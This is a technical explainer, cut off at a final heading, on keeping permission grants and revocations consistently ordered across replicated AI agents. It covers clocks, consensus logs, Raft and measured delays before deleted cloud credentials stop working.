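# Keeping permission grants and revocations in one order across replicated AI agents

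## Why the order of permission changes matters

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching a file store, writing to a database or sending a payment. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe access control as determining which resources an agent may reach, which operations it may perform and under what conditions. When an agent runs as a single program with one list of permissions, those permissions are easy to change. Someone edits the list, and the agent's next action is checked against the new version.

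A company with many customers may run many copies of the same agent at once in different parts of the world. Each copy, called an agent replica, works from its own record of what it may do, and that record can be out of date. According to Parakhin (2026) in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, every token, the digital pass a program shows to a service, is a cached copy of a permission that existed when somebody issued the token. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal research and engineering platform, though this is a count of agents, not of copies sharing one permission.

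A grant allows a named agent to do a named kind of action, and a revocation withdraws an earlier grant. It is hard to get every replica to apply these changes in the same order, and soon enough to affect what the agents do.

### Three replicas and three changes

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent as replica A in Europe, replica B in North America and replica C in Asia. The replicas do not move money themselves. Each sends its calls to a tool gateway in its region, which admits or refuses them, and a payment service carries out the calls that the gateway admits. The resulting payment is an effect, a lasting change in the outside world. One morning the administrators make three changes:

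- G1 grants the agent the right to issue refunds of up to $500.
- R1 revokes that right.
- G2 grants it again, with a limit of $50.

Replica A receives G1 and then R1, and ends with no right to issue refunds. Replica B receives R1 first, when it has nothing to withdraw, so R1 does nothing. G1 then arrives and leaves replica B with a $500 limit. G1 and R1 therefore do not commute, meaning that their result depends on their order. Adding G2 makes six possible orders of arrival. If each message overwrites the record, the last one to arrive decides the outcome, so two of the six orders end at $50, two at no refunds and two at $500. Nothing in replica B's record points to a fault, because replica B has received every message and applied each one correctly.

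If R1 names G1 explicitly, a replica that receives R1 before G1 can keep a note to discard G1 when it arrives. This partial fix does not handle the broader revocation an administrator might use in an emergency, "withdraw every refund right this agent has", if a colleague issues G2 at about the same time. The revocation could reasonably be read as covering G2 or as leaving it in force, but all three replicas have to adopt the same reading, and the two messages do not specify which one.

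### Timestamps

Stamping every change with the time and letting the latest stamp win can leave a revoked permission in force if the clocks disagree. Suppose an administrator issues G1 at 10:00:00.0 from a console with an accurate clock. Two seconds later, a colleague spots the mistake and issues R1 from a second console whose clock is 2.3 seconds behind. R1 is therefore stamped 09:59:59.7, 0.3 seconds before G1. All three replicas receive both messages, compare the stamps and keep G1, so their states match but the agent can still refund $500.

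How likely is such a clock? Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, the founding paper on this problem, puts the error of a typical crystal clock at no more than one part in a million. That is under 0.09 seconds a day, so a clock at that limit needs almost four weeks without correction to fall 2.3 seconds behind. Regular synchronisation prevents this, but some error remains. Lamport proves that machines which keep exchanging timestamped messages can hold their clocks to within roughly

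ε ≈ d(2κτ + ξ)

of each other. Here d is the largest number of network hops between any two machines, κ the drift rate, τ the interval between messages and ξ the unpredictable part of the message delay. Take three regions with direct links (d = 1), a message every 10 seconds and 0.05 seconds of unpredictable delay. Drift then contributes 0.00002 seconds and the network nearly all the rest, so the clocks agree to about 0.05 seconds.

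That accuracy is enough for a colleague who reacts in two seconds, but too coarse for a monitoring program that revokes a bad grant 0.02 seconds after seeing it. Lamport's general condition is that clocks must disagree by less than the shortest time in which an event on one machine can cause an event on another (with a tiny correction for drift). That time is seconds for two people on the telephone, but it can be a fraction of a millisecond for two programs in the same building.

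Current agent designs still compare times. *VERA* (2026), a scheme for revoking links in chains of delegated permissions, counts a link as revoked at time t if its log contains a revocation of that link timestamped t or earlier. If a gateway took t from a clock that was 2.3 seconds behind, it could keep admitting calls for up to 2.3 seconds after the revocation entered its log.

### Order without clocks

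Lamport's alternative is based on what the machines can observe. Event a happened before event b if both occur on one machine and a comes first, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In effect, a happened before b if a could have influenced b, so the resulting order is called causal order. If the second console had received G1 before its user issued R1, then G1 happened before R1. If a third administrator issues G2, and neither that administrator nor R1's author had received the other's change when issuing their own, then G2 and R1 are concurrent and causal order does not rank them.

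This is not enough for permissions, as the emergency sweep showed. Replicas need to share a total order, which ranks every pair of changes. Lamport builds one from counters. Each machine raises its counter between events and attaches its value to every message. A machine that receives a message makes sure its own counter is higher than the attached value. Sorting events by counter value and breaking ties with a fixed ranking of machines gives a total order in which causes always precede their effects.

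The order that all replicas share can still be wrong. Suppose the first console's counter is at 7 when it issues G1, and the second console's is at 3. If the second console receives G1 over the network, its counter jumps to 8 and R1 gets 9. If the colleague hears about G1 by phone instead, R1 gets 4 and is placed before G1, so every replica ends with a $500 limit. Lamport describes this case, with two computers and a phone call, and observes that no method based only on events inside the system can prevent it. One fix is for the caller to read out G1's number so that the colleague can require a higher one for R1.

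A permission log records changes in a total order, with G1 as entry 1, R1 as entry 2 and G2 as entry 3. If replica B receives entry 2 first, it can detect that entry 1 is missing and wait for it. Replicas that start from the same state and apply the same entries in the same order finish in the same state. Lamport later wrote in a note on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* that this was the paper's real subject and that hardly any reader had noticed.

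However, the 1978 method lets a machine apply a change only after it has heard from every other machine, so one failure halts them all. Without reference to physical time, the other machines can't tell a failed machine from a slow one. Later designs use an ordering service, a small group of servers separate from the agent replicas, to number the changes, and require agreement from only a quorum. A quorum is a set of servers large enough that any two such sets share a member. With three servers, any two form a quorum. If two of them have stored R1, anyone who later asks two servers will reach at least one that has it, even if one server is down. Raft, a widely used consensus protocol, relies on this overlap.

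A total order fixes the sequence of changes, but a replica may have read only part of it. Replica B might hold only entry 1 and keep issuing refunds, even though it agrees with the other replicas about the order. Linearizability is a stronger property that rules this out. A linearizable system behaves as if there were one copy of the data, so a read sees every write completed before the read began. If the console reports R1 complete at 10:00:02 and replica B queries the ordering service at 10:00:03, the answer must include R1. The guarantee covers only queries, so a replica that acts on its stored record without querying gets no benefit from it.

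### From the log to the last payment

"The permission is revoked" can refer to four events, which happen at different times in a distributed system. The times below are an invented example of a revocation that goes reasonably well.

| Event | What happens in the refund example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The ordering service enters R1 in the permission log | 10:00:02 |
| Learned | Replica B receives R1 and updates its record | 10:00:05 |
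| Enforced | The gateway in North America begins to refuse calls made under G1 | 10:00:09 |
| Effects stopped | The payment service completes the last refund that the gateway admitted under G1 | 10:00:40 |

The revocation window is the time between a revocation and the last successful use of the old permission. If the gateway accepts its last refund under G1 at 10:00:08, the window is six seconds. Deleted cloud credentials have such windows too. A revoked permission that a replica or gateway still accepts is called stale authority.

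A familiar problem is that a revoked permission can keep working until the revocation reaches every system that checks it. Moshenko (2021) illustrates this with an invented office in *Enforcing Causal Ordering in Distributed Systems*, a blog post for the permissions company Authzed. The staff revoke an intern's access in the employee directory, but the door locks copy the directory only at midnight, so he can still walk back in before then. Parakhin represents this interval with separate states, in which a revocation has been sent but not confirmed, and argues that analyses that treat revocation as instantaneous underestimate the damage.

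Learning and enforcement need not follow the table's order, since a gateway can start refusing calls before the replica receives R1. The gateway also matters more, because a replica that has received R1 may be faulty or under an attacker's control and send the call anyway. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, separate ordering a revocation from enforcing it. In their protocol, a central ledger first retires the old authority, which stops anyone from issuing new permissions under it. Each service that produces effects then sets up its own barrier, and a call can still get through between the two steps. In their small test suite, an already scheduled effect went through in the run that changed only the ledger, and the services rejected it in the two runs that added barriers.

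Such a barrier usually relies on an epoch, a number that increases with each change of authority. The receiver applies a fence, a rule that rejects any request with an epoch older than the newest one it has received. If G1 has epoch 1, R1 epoch 2 and G2 epoch 3, then a gateway that has received epoch 3 rejects a $400 refund that replica B sends under epoch 1, no matter how late it arrives or what replica B's record contains. Until the gateway receives an epoch newer than 1, the fence doesn't block that refund.

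*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) proposes that a grant carry both a permission version and the revision of the object the agent intends to change. The component that dispatches tool calls must refuse the grant if the object has changed since that revision. A permission epoch alone would not catch the case where replica B has a current right to issue refunds but a customer's order has changed since B read it, perhaps because replica A has already refunded it.

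None of this affects a call that the payment service has already accepted. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has submitted; stopping the request's effect requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out. If the payment service times out, the revocation blocks a second attempt, but the shop still doesn't know whether the first payment went through. The shop has to ask the payment service, and until it gets an answer it should assume the money may be gone.

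### When the message cannot get through

A partition is a network failure that leaves two groups of machines running but unable to reach each other. Suppose one separates Asia from the other regions at 10:00:01, a second before R1. Replica C, its gateway and a local payment service are on one side, and the ordering service is on the other. Replica C can still issue refunds, but it can't receive the revocation. A break between replica C and its own gateway would be harmless, because no refund request could get through.

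During that morning's outage, the gateway in Asia receives no messages from the ordering service, whether or not the administrator issues R1. Any rule it follows must therefore produce the same behaviour in both cases. If it admits refunds, it may be acting on a permission the administrator has revoked, and if it refuses them, it may block legitimate refunds even though nothing has been revoked. No protocol can avoid this choice, because a revocation cannot reach the gateway until the connection returns.

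The general form of this problem is the CAP theorem, which Moshenko summarises as a trade-off between consistency and availability. The door locks in his story stay available but give up consistency, while stores built on voting, such as etcd, keep their answers consistent but can become unavailable after enough faults. If the authority waits for every holder of a permission to acknowledge its revocation, Parakhin notes, a single offline agent makes the process hang or leaves the old permission usable. Zhu and Wang's protocol at least keeps the uncertainty visible by reporting "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and it never counts a timeout as a successful stop.

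A gateway that fails closed refuses actions when it cannot check the current permissions, and one that fails open allows them. A lease combines the two. It is a permission that expires at a stated time unless someone renews it, so the gateway admits refunds until the lease expires and refuses them afterwards. The choice can also differ by tool. During an outage, the gateway in Asia might refuse refunds but keep admitting queries about delivery dates, where outdated permissions do little harm. If replica C handles one refund a minute and the partition lasts two hours, failing closed keeps 120 customers waiting, while failing open could let through up to $60,000 in payments that the shop had already forbidden.

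## Deleted cloud credentials that still work

An AI agent that uses a cloud service usually holds a credential for it, commonly an API key, which is a string of characters the agent sends with every request. In Google's guide *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, Yankulin notes that people hand over such keys to run AI agents, and that a key works for anyone who has it. All the replicas of an agent can therefore share one key, and an administrator can revoke their access together by deleting it. The replicas don't need to be notified, because the servers that check the key can refuse it. Researchers have measured how long servers at Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) take to start refusing a deleted key.

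### Google API keys

Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes a test that the security company Aikido published in May 2026. The researchers ran ten trials over two days. In each, they created a key, deleted it and sent three to five authenticated requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. The revocation window ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16.

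The true maximum could be higher. Aikido kept its request rate low to limit the load on Google's servers, and Leon can't say whether a higher rate would have produced a longer window. Results also varied widely between trials. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

Success rates also varied by location in five more trials, in which virtual machines in three Google regions used the same deleted key at the same time. During the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded, compared with 60% from western Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one. Leon had expected the key to keep working longest on the machines furthest from the United States. He could not explain the result from outside Google,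 since a machine in Singapore does not necessarily send its requests to servers in Singapore. If the shop's three replicas had shared that key, Google would have refused most calls from replica C in Asia but accepted about half of those from replica B in North America.

The delay is specific to this type of key. Aikido saw it with keys for Google's maps and its BigQuery database as well as for Gemini, Google's AI model. Gemini keys in a newer format stopped working in about a minute, and keys for service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, stopped in about 5 seconds.

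### AWS and other providers

The security company OFFENSAI found that a deleted AWS access key kept working for about 4 seconds. Bug.hr's *Googlevi API ključevi ostaju aktivni i do pola sata nakon brisanja*, a Croatian news report, dates that finding to December 2025. *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* reports a consistent result when the AWS test was repeated. In its tests of other companies, disabling a Google service account took about 5 seconds to take effect, and disabling an account in Microsoft's Entra directory about 14. These timings are rougher than Aikido's because they come from scripts that checked an account's status about once a second.

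An agent that makes 5 calls a second could make 4,800 calls in Aikido's median window of 16 minutes. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other measurements.

| Credential | Approximate window | Measured by | Calls at 5 a second (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google API key, longest trial | 23 minutes | Leon | 6,900 |
| Google API key, median trial | 16 minutes | Leon | 4,800 |
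| Newer Gemini API key | 1 minute | Leon | 300 |
| Google service account key | 5 seconds | Leon | 25 |
| AWS access key | 4 seconds | OFFENSAI | 20 |

The last column counts attempted calls, many of which the servers would refuse. At the median success rates in Aikido's regional trials, roughly 2,350 of the 4,800 calls would succeed from the eastern United States and 1,060 from Southeast Asia. These numbers are for one replica, so three replicas each calling at the same rate would triple them.

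### Why the console and the servers disagree

AWS documents the cause. Its permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), has a control plane, which holds the authoritative record of who may do what, and a data plane in each region, which is essentially a read-only copy of that record used to allow or deny requests made there. According to AWS, a single control plane in Northern Virginia serves all its commercial regions and sends each change to their data planes.

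An administrator who deletes a key changes the record in the control plane. AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* explains that anyone who reads the control plane straight afterwards gets the new version, so the key looks deleted to the administrator. The data plane is only eventually consistent, so its copies may disagree for a while before they all reach the new version. AWS puts the delay at "several seconds or longer". AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* attributes it to the time data takes to travel between servers and between regions, and to caches, temporary copies that a server may keep using until they time out.

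*Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* also reports a test on Alibaba Cloud in which a revocation was visible in the record about six seconds before the servers enforced it. At 14:46:30 the tester attached a rule that denied a test user every action, and a query returned the new rule within the same second. The user could still list policies until 14:46:36.

Leon writes that Google documents IAM as eventually consistent but does not specifically document the delay for its API keys. The results fit eventual consistency, since some servers refused a deleted key within seconds and others accepted it for 23 minutes.

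This also explains why some requests can succeed while others are refused. If 40% of the servers that might receive a request still hold the old record, and each request goes to one of them at random, about 40% of requests will succeed, in no particular order. Many programs treat a refusal as a temporary fault and try again, and a replica that tries a call three times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.6³). The replica could keep working this way without any fault or ill intent, and its logs would look like those of an agent with an unreliable connection.

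For the same reason, a single refusal doesn't prove that a key has stopped working. If 22% of requests still succeed, as in the median for Southeast Asia, ten test requests will all fail about 8% of the time (0.78¹⁰). At a success rate of 5%, twenty requests will all fail 36% of the time. These figures assume random routing. If the network tends to send one machine's requests to the same few servers, refusals seen from that machine are even weaker evidence. Aikido's method partly allowed for this by waiting several minutes after the last success.

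Google's console doesn't show conclusively whether a deleted key has stopped working. Google stated in the deletion dialog that the key "can no longer be used to make API requests", but Aikido's results contradict this. An administrator can watch the console's traffic graph for successful requests made with a particular key. But the graph groups the rejected requests from all of a project's deleted keys under one label, so a rejected call could come from the leaked key or from a forgotten program using an older one.

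### Changes that overtake each other

Administrators can also leave a credential in place and change what it allows. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, last updated in August 2026, warns that an account might still be able to use a role that an administrator has recently revoked. The delay depends on the method:

- A direct edit to a policy typically takes effect in 2 minutes, but can take 7 minutes or longer.
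- A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes, but can take hours or longer. Removing an account from a group is generally slower than adding one.

So a later change can take effect before an earlier one. Suppose the shop managed its refund rights on such a system. R1 removes the agent from a group whose members may refund $500, and ten minutes later G2 edits a policy to allow refunds of $50. G2 could reach a server an hour before R1. For that hour the agent would hold both rights and could still refund $500. With a numbered permission log, the server would have waited for R1 before applying G2. Google's estimates do help an administrator choose a method. In an emergency, a policy that denies the action should usually work sooner than removing the agent from a group.

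### Availability against prompt revocation

The providers have good reason to accept these delays. Every call to an AWS service depends on a permission check, so a slow or broken check would slow or break everything else. AWS says its identity system handled a couple of thousand checks a second in 2011 and over half a billion calls a second by early 2023. With local copies, a program in Singapore doesn't have to wait for a message to travel to Northern Virginia and back before every action, and losing the connection to Northern Virginia doesn't stop work in a region whose own machines are healthy.

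AWS says that customers in a region cut off by a network fault can keep authenticating with long-term access keys indefinitely. Administrators may be unable to remove permissions during the fault, and changes they made shortly before it may not affect what a credential can do. The region in effect fails open for every permission in its local copy, and the 4-second window doesn't indicate how long a revoked key could keep working.

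Temporary credentials may not solve this problem, even though they expire by themselves as a lease does. AWS says customers can request new ones from a regional endpoint for at least 24 hours during such a break. A lease limits stale authority only if its holder has to renew it with a service that would have received the revocation.

Leon accepts eventual consistency for most services, where nobody notices the lag, but argues that authentication needs a different trade-off because people expect a deleted credential to stop working immediately. The delay also hampers services that create a key for one short job and then delete it, since they can't assume the key is useless until 23 minutes after deletion.

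The best evidence for this view is Google's service account keys, which operate at the same scale and stop working in about 5 seconds. Bug.hr reports that Google called a fix for the older keys infeasible. That is hard to reconcile with the faster types, though the older keys may depend on systems that outsiders cannot see. The comparison suggests that scale alone cannot explain a 23-minute delay, but it isn't evidence against eventual consistency itself, since the faster keys also stop working only after a delay. Intermediate designs also exist. In Google's permission system Zanzibar, for example, a request can require a sufficiently recent copy of the record.

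### What has changed since

Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reported that Google considered the delay a known property of the system, not a security issue. The article added that Google might change its mind, but it is unclear whether it has since fixed the delay. Yankulin's guide soundly advises users to delete a compromised key first, but does not mention that the key may keep working after deletion. Leon recommends assuming that a deleted key will work for another 30 minutes and monitoring its use during that time.

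According to Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence*, AWS now prevents a deactivated access key from creating a new key, but permission changes in general still take a few seconds to spread. AWS advises customers to keep such changes out of the time-critical parts of their applications and to verify that a change has spread before relying on it.

It also offers session policies, which take effect immediately and do not have to spread. A program that starts a temporary session can attach one to narrow what that session may do. The shop could start each replica with only the rights its current job requires, so that fewer rights would remain to be withdrawn if a revocation arrived late. But the policy has to be in place when the session starts, so an administrator cannot use it to withdraw a right halfway through.

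*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". A Google service account key could be dead by then if its owner deleted it within 55 seconds of the discovery. At Aikido's median, an older Google API key would still work for 15 minutes after the sixty seconds were up, even if its owner deleted it the moment someone found the leak.

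## Raft and a replicated permission log

On Google Cloud, a later permission change can take effect before an earlier one. A numbered permission log prevents this, but something has to assign the numbers. If a single server assigned them, its failure would stop every grant and revocation, and a broken disk could erase a revocation the administrator had already seen confirmed. An ordering service reduces both risks by keeping the same log on several servers, usually through state machine replication.

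A state machine here is a program whose next state depends only on its current state and the next command, so servers that apply the same log reach the same state. For permissions, the state is a table of who may do what, and the commands are grants and revocations. Every server therefore applies the emergency order "withdraw every refund right this agent has" to the agent's refund grants with lower entry numbers than the order and leaves later ones in place.

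Each command has to give the same result on every server. "Allow refunds until noon" would break this rule if each server checked its own clock when it applied the entry, because a fast server and a slow one could get different results for whether noon had passed.

A consensus algorithm keeps the logs identical. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft as an alternative to Paxos, Lamport's older algorithm. Basic Paxos settles a single decision. A log needs a series of decisions, and multi-Paxos, the extension that produces one, has no single agreed form. Raft gives a result equivalent to multi-Paxos but is designed around the log from the start. It is most similar to Oki and Liskov's Viewstamped Replication, which also works through a leader. Viewstamped Replication can elect a leader that lacks some of the agreed entries and then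 supply them, whereas Raft elects only a server that already has them.

Raft's designers, Ongaro and Ousterhout, tested whether it was easier to learn than Paxos by giving 43 students a quiz on each algorithm. Of these, 33 scored higher on Raft, even though 15 of the 43 already had some experience with Paxos. Ease of understanding has practical value here. Ongaro and Ousterhout quote the engineers of Chubby, Google's lock service, who found such large gaps between the description of Paxos and a working system that they expected to end up with an unproven protocol.

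### Terms, elections and entries

Suppose the shop's ordering service has five servers, S1 to S5. Any three form a quorum, so the service keeps working with two down. One server is the leader, and every grant and revocation goes through it. The others are followers.

Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. The leader sends regular messages called heartbeats. A follower that receives none within its election timeout adds one to the term number, votes for itself and asks the other servers for their votes. Each server has one vote per term and a candidate needs three, so two candidates can't both win. If no candidate gets three, another term begins. Each server picks its timeout at random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so that one server usually starts an election well before the rest.

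The term number is a leadership epoch. A server rejects any request that carries an older term than its own, and a leader that receives a higher term steps down. This keeps a former leader from changing the log, but a tool gateway can't use the term to detect revocations. The term rises when the leader changes, even if no permission has changed, and it stays the same when a revocation enters the log. The gateway needs a number that rises whenever permissions change, such as the entry number.

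A change passes through four steps:

1. The leader adds it to its own log with the next entry number and the current term.
2. The leader sends it to the followers, along with the number and term of the entry before it. A follower whose log does not contain that earlier entry refuses the new one. The leader then works backwards to the last point where the two logs agree and replaces everything after it.
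3. Once three servers, including the leader, have stored the entry, it is committed. The leader applies it to its table and confirms it to the administrator.
4. The leader's next messages include the number of the latest committed entry, and the followers apply everything up to that number in order.

Because of the check in step 2, if two logs contain an entry with the same number and term, they are identical up to that entry.

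The leader commits an entry after one exchange of messages with the two fastest followers, so the two slowest don't delay it. Ongaro and Ousterhout expect an exchange to take between 0.5 and 20 milliseconds, depending on how fast the servers write to storage. A shop that spread its five servers over three continents would have to add the time messages take to travel between them.

### A revocation interrupted by a crash

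Suppose entry 41 grants the agent refunds of up to $500, and all five servers have applied it. In term 7 the leader, S1, receives a revocation and adds it to its log as entry 42. S1 copies the entry to S2, then crashes. The entry is now on two servers, one short of a quorum, and S1 has not confirmed the revocation, so the administrator's console reports a timeout.

The outcome depends on the next election. A server refuses to vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The log whose last entry has the later term is more up to date, and if the terms are equal, the longer log is.

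- If S2 times out first, its log is ahead of the logs on S3, S4 and S5, and all three vote for it. S2 finishes copying entry 42, and the revocation survives.
- If S3 times out first, S2 refuses to vote for it, but S4 and S5 agree. With its own vote, S3 has three. It writes something else as entry 42, and S2 has to replace the revocation with that. S1 has to do the same when it restarts.

If the four remaining servers are equally likely to time out first, and the first to do so wins the election, the revocation has a one in four chance of surviving. Its chances improve if S5 also fails, because neither S3 nor S4 can then win without S2's vote, so only S2 can become leader while S1 is away.

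Discarding the entry doesn't contradict anything the administrator was told, because no server had confirmed it. According to course slides from Princeton University, a majority of the servers would have held the discarded entries if they had been committed. But the administrator can't tell from a timeout which of the two outcomes occurred. Until the service confirms the revocation, the safe assumption is that the agent can still refund $500.

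The administrator therefore has to retry, and a careless retry can withdraw rights granted since the first attempt. Suppose the revocation survived as entry 42, and a colleague has since granted the agent a $50 refund limit as entry 43. If the console sends "withdraw every refund right" as a new request, it becomes entry 44 and withdraws the $50 grant too.

Ongaro and Ousterhout prevent such repeats with request identifiers. Each client, here the console, gives every command a unique serial number, and the state machine stores the latest number it has processed for that client, along with the reply. If the same number arrives again, the state machine returns the stored reply and changes nothing. This record is part of the replicated state, so a new leader has it too.

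The protection fails if a colleague repeats the request from a different console, because the service stores the numbers separately for each client and treats the repeat as a new request. It also doesn't help if the crash erased the revocation, because the second attempt is then the first to take effect. That attempt enters the log after the colleague's $50 grant and withdraws it, even though the administrator issued the original order before that grant existed. A revocation that names entry 41 avoids both problems because it withdraws the same grant wherever it appears in the log.

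### Why a committed revocation survives

Now suppose S1 copied entry 42 to both S2 and S3 before crashing. Three servers have the entry, so it is committed. S4's log ends at entry 41, so if S4 stands for election, S2 and S3 will not vote for it, and it can get only its own vote and S5's. Only S2 or S3 can win, and both have the revocation.

The same holds for any number of servers n. A quorum has at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 members, so the sizes of any two quorums add up to at least n + 1, and the two must share at least one server. With five servers, the sizes add up to at least 3 + 3 = 6, so every future leader needs a vote from S1, S2 or S3.

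The voting rule compares only the last entries, however. Could a server without entry 42 win because its last entry came from a later term? Ongaro and Ousterhout prove that it could not. The argument begins with the first leader elected after term 7:

- No entry from a later term exists yet, because only leaders create entries.
- At least one of this leader's voters had already stored entry 42. It could not have stored the entry after voting, because by then it would have rejected S1's messages as out of date.
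- That voter's log ended with an entry from term 7. To get its vote, the candidate's last entry had to come from term 7 as well, and its log had to be at least as long.
- S1 created all of term 7's entries, and a log that matches S1's at entry 42 or beyond must include entry 42.

So the first new leader has the revocation in its log, and every entry it creates comes after the revocation. The same argument applies to each later leader.

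All this depends on each Raft server saving its term, vote and log entries to disk before it replies to a message. If S2 lost its disk and rejoined under its old name with an empty log, it could vote for S4. With S5's vote as well, S4 would have three votes, including its own, and could overwrite a revocation that the administrator had seen confirmed. Operators should therefore treat a machine that has lost its disk as a new server. Raft, unlike PBFT, does not guard against a server that misreports its log, which could do the same harm.

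Adding servers can also break the overlap. Suppose the shop had started with S1, S2 and S3 and switched directly to all five. The servers can't all switch at the same instant, so for a moment S1 and S2 could be a majority of the old three while S3, S4 and S5 were a majority of the new five. S1 and S2 could then commit a revocation that the other three had never received. Raft therefore uses an intermediate stage in which every decision needs a majority of the old set and a majority of the new one.

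### When three copies are not enough

The rule that three copies commit an entry applies only to entries from the current leader's own term. The example below, adapted from one by Ongaro and Ousterhout, shows why. Each row gives the content of entry 42 on each server, with the term in which a leader created it.

| What happens | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term 7: S1 copies the revocation to S2, then crashes | revocation (7) | revocation (7) | none | none | none |
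| Term 8: S5 wins with votes from S3 and S4, writes a blank entry, then crashes | revocation (7) | revocation (7) | none | none | blank (8) |
| Term 9: S1 returns, wins, copies the revocation to S3, then crashes again | revocation (7) | revocation (7) | revocation (7) | none | blank (8) |
| Term 10: S5 returns and wins with votes from S2, S3 and S4 | revocation (7) | blank (8) | blank (8) | blank (8) | blank (8) |

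At the end of term 9, the revocation is on three of the five servers. S5 can still win the next election, because its last entry is from term 8 and the others' last entries are from term 7 or earlier. If it wins, it overwrites the revocation on S2 and S3, and on S1 when that server returns. If S1 had counted the three copies in term 9 and reported the revocation to the administrator as complete, the report would have been false.

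Under Raft's rule, S1 can't commit entry 42 until a majority has stored an entry from term 9. Each new leader creates a blank entry at the start of its term, which here would be entry 43. Once S1, S2 and S3 have entry 43, their logs end in term 9 and S5 can't get a third vote. Entry 43 is then committed, and entry 42 with it. A monitoring program that inspected the servers' disks and declared the revocation final as soon as three servers had stored it would be wrong in this case.

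### Committed but missed

Committing a revocation fixes its place in the order, which is only the first of the four events in the refund example. When S1 commits entry 42, S4 and S5 may not have received it. S2 and S3 have stored it but won't apply it until S1's next message shows that it is committed. For that short time, four of the five permission tables still allow refunds of $500.

In the Raft paper, a follower that has fallen behind does little harm because clients talk only to the leader, and a follower that receives a request redirects the client. A shop with gateways on three continents might let each gateway ask the nearest server to save time. If the gateway in Asia asks server S5 about a refund permission before S5 has learned that it was revoked, the gateway allows refunds that are no longer authorized.

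A gateway that asks the leader can still get an outdated answer. Suppose a network fault cuts the leader, S1, off from the other four servers but not from the gateway in Europe. The four elect S3, which commits the revocation. No message with the higher term has reached S1, so it still acts as leader and reports to the gateway that refunds are allowed.

Ongaro and Ousterhout require the leader to exchange heartbeats with a majority before it answers a read. The isolated S1 can't complete that exchange, so it can't answer. A newly elected leader must also commit its blank entry first. Its log contains every committed entry, but until it commits the blank one, it can't determine which entries those are. The answer is linearizable if the leader takes both precautions and has applied every entry committed by the time the read arrived. Each check requires one exchange of messages, although a single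 exchange can serve all the checks waiting at that moment.

Even a linearizable read can be out of date by the time the gateway acts on it. If the revocation commits a millisecond after the gateway's check, the gateway will still admit the refund. Preventing this requires a design that puts actions and permission changes in a single order, as LogAct does.

A leader can avoid the exchange by holding a lease on its leadership. In Raft, a server that has recently heard from a leader refuses to vote for anyone else until the minimum election timeout has passed. If that minimum is 500 milliseconds, a leader whose heartbeat has reached a majority can expect to have no successor for 500 milliseconds after sending it, and could answer checks from its own table for, say, 450. This is safe only if the servers' clocks run at nearly the same rate. If somebody suspends the virtual machine that runs S1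 and its clock stops too, S1 may count 450 milliseconds while the other servers count several seconds. They could elect a new leader and commit the revocation, and S1 could still answer that refunds were allowed after it resumes. Clock errors can delay the rest of Raft but can't make its logs inconsistent.

Alternatively, each permission check can include a minimum log position. When the leader confirms the revocation, it can return the entry's number, 42, to the console, which can pass it to the gateways. A gateway can then check with any server whether the agent may issue refunds as of entry 42 or later. If S5 has applied entries only through 41, it must catch up before answering or redirect the gateway to another server. This check needs neither accurate clocks nor a majority of servers, but it protects only gateways that have received the new number. A gateway that still requests an answer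 as of entry 41 or later can get an outdated approval.

S5 can also combine the methods. It asks the leader for the latest committed position, the leader confirms that position with a majority, and S5 answers from its own table once it has caught up to that position. The gateway in Asia still has to wait for a message to cross the ocean, but the leader doesn't have to evaluate every permission check.

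None of these methods helps if replica B acts on its own stored copy without asking, so the gateway has to make the check.

### Revocations on the smaller side of a partition

Suppose the shop runs S1 and S2 in Europe, S3 and S4 in North America, and S5 in Asia. It can lose any one region and still have a quorum. A partition then cuts Europe off while S1 is the leader, and an administrator in Europe issues the revocation.

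S1 records the revocation as entry 42 and copies it to S2, but it can't reach a third server, so the revocation stays uncommitted until the partition ends. Meanwhile, S3, S4 and S5 elect a new leader and can commit other changes, possibly including a new grant to the same agent. When the connection returns, S1 receives a message with a higher term and steps down, and the new leader replaces S1's entry 42 with its own. The revocation never takes effect anywhere, including the region where the administrator issued it.

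The console should therefore show such a revocation as pending until it commits, and the administrator should not assume that a submitted revocation has taken effect. If the administrator can phone a colleague in North America, the colleague can issue the revocation there, and it will commit normally. Otherwise the administrator has to resend it after the partition ends, with the same request identifier.

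Refusing a call requires no agreement between regions, so the administrator can also configure the European gateway directly to stop admitting refunds. The block takes effect at once, but only at that gateway. Somebody has to add the revocation to the log later, or the block will exist only in that gateway's settings.

A revocation issued in North America commits within moments, but the European gateway can't receive it. If that gateway requires answers confirmed by a majority, it fails closed, because S1 can't provide them. If it accepts S1's unconfirmed answers, it fails open. If all three regions lose contact with one another, no region has three servers, so nobody can change a permission.

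### S-Bus: consensus for agents' shared work

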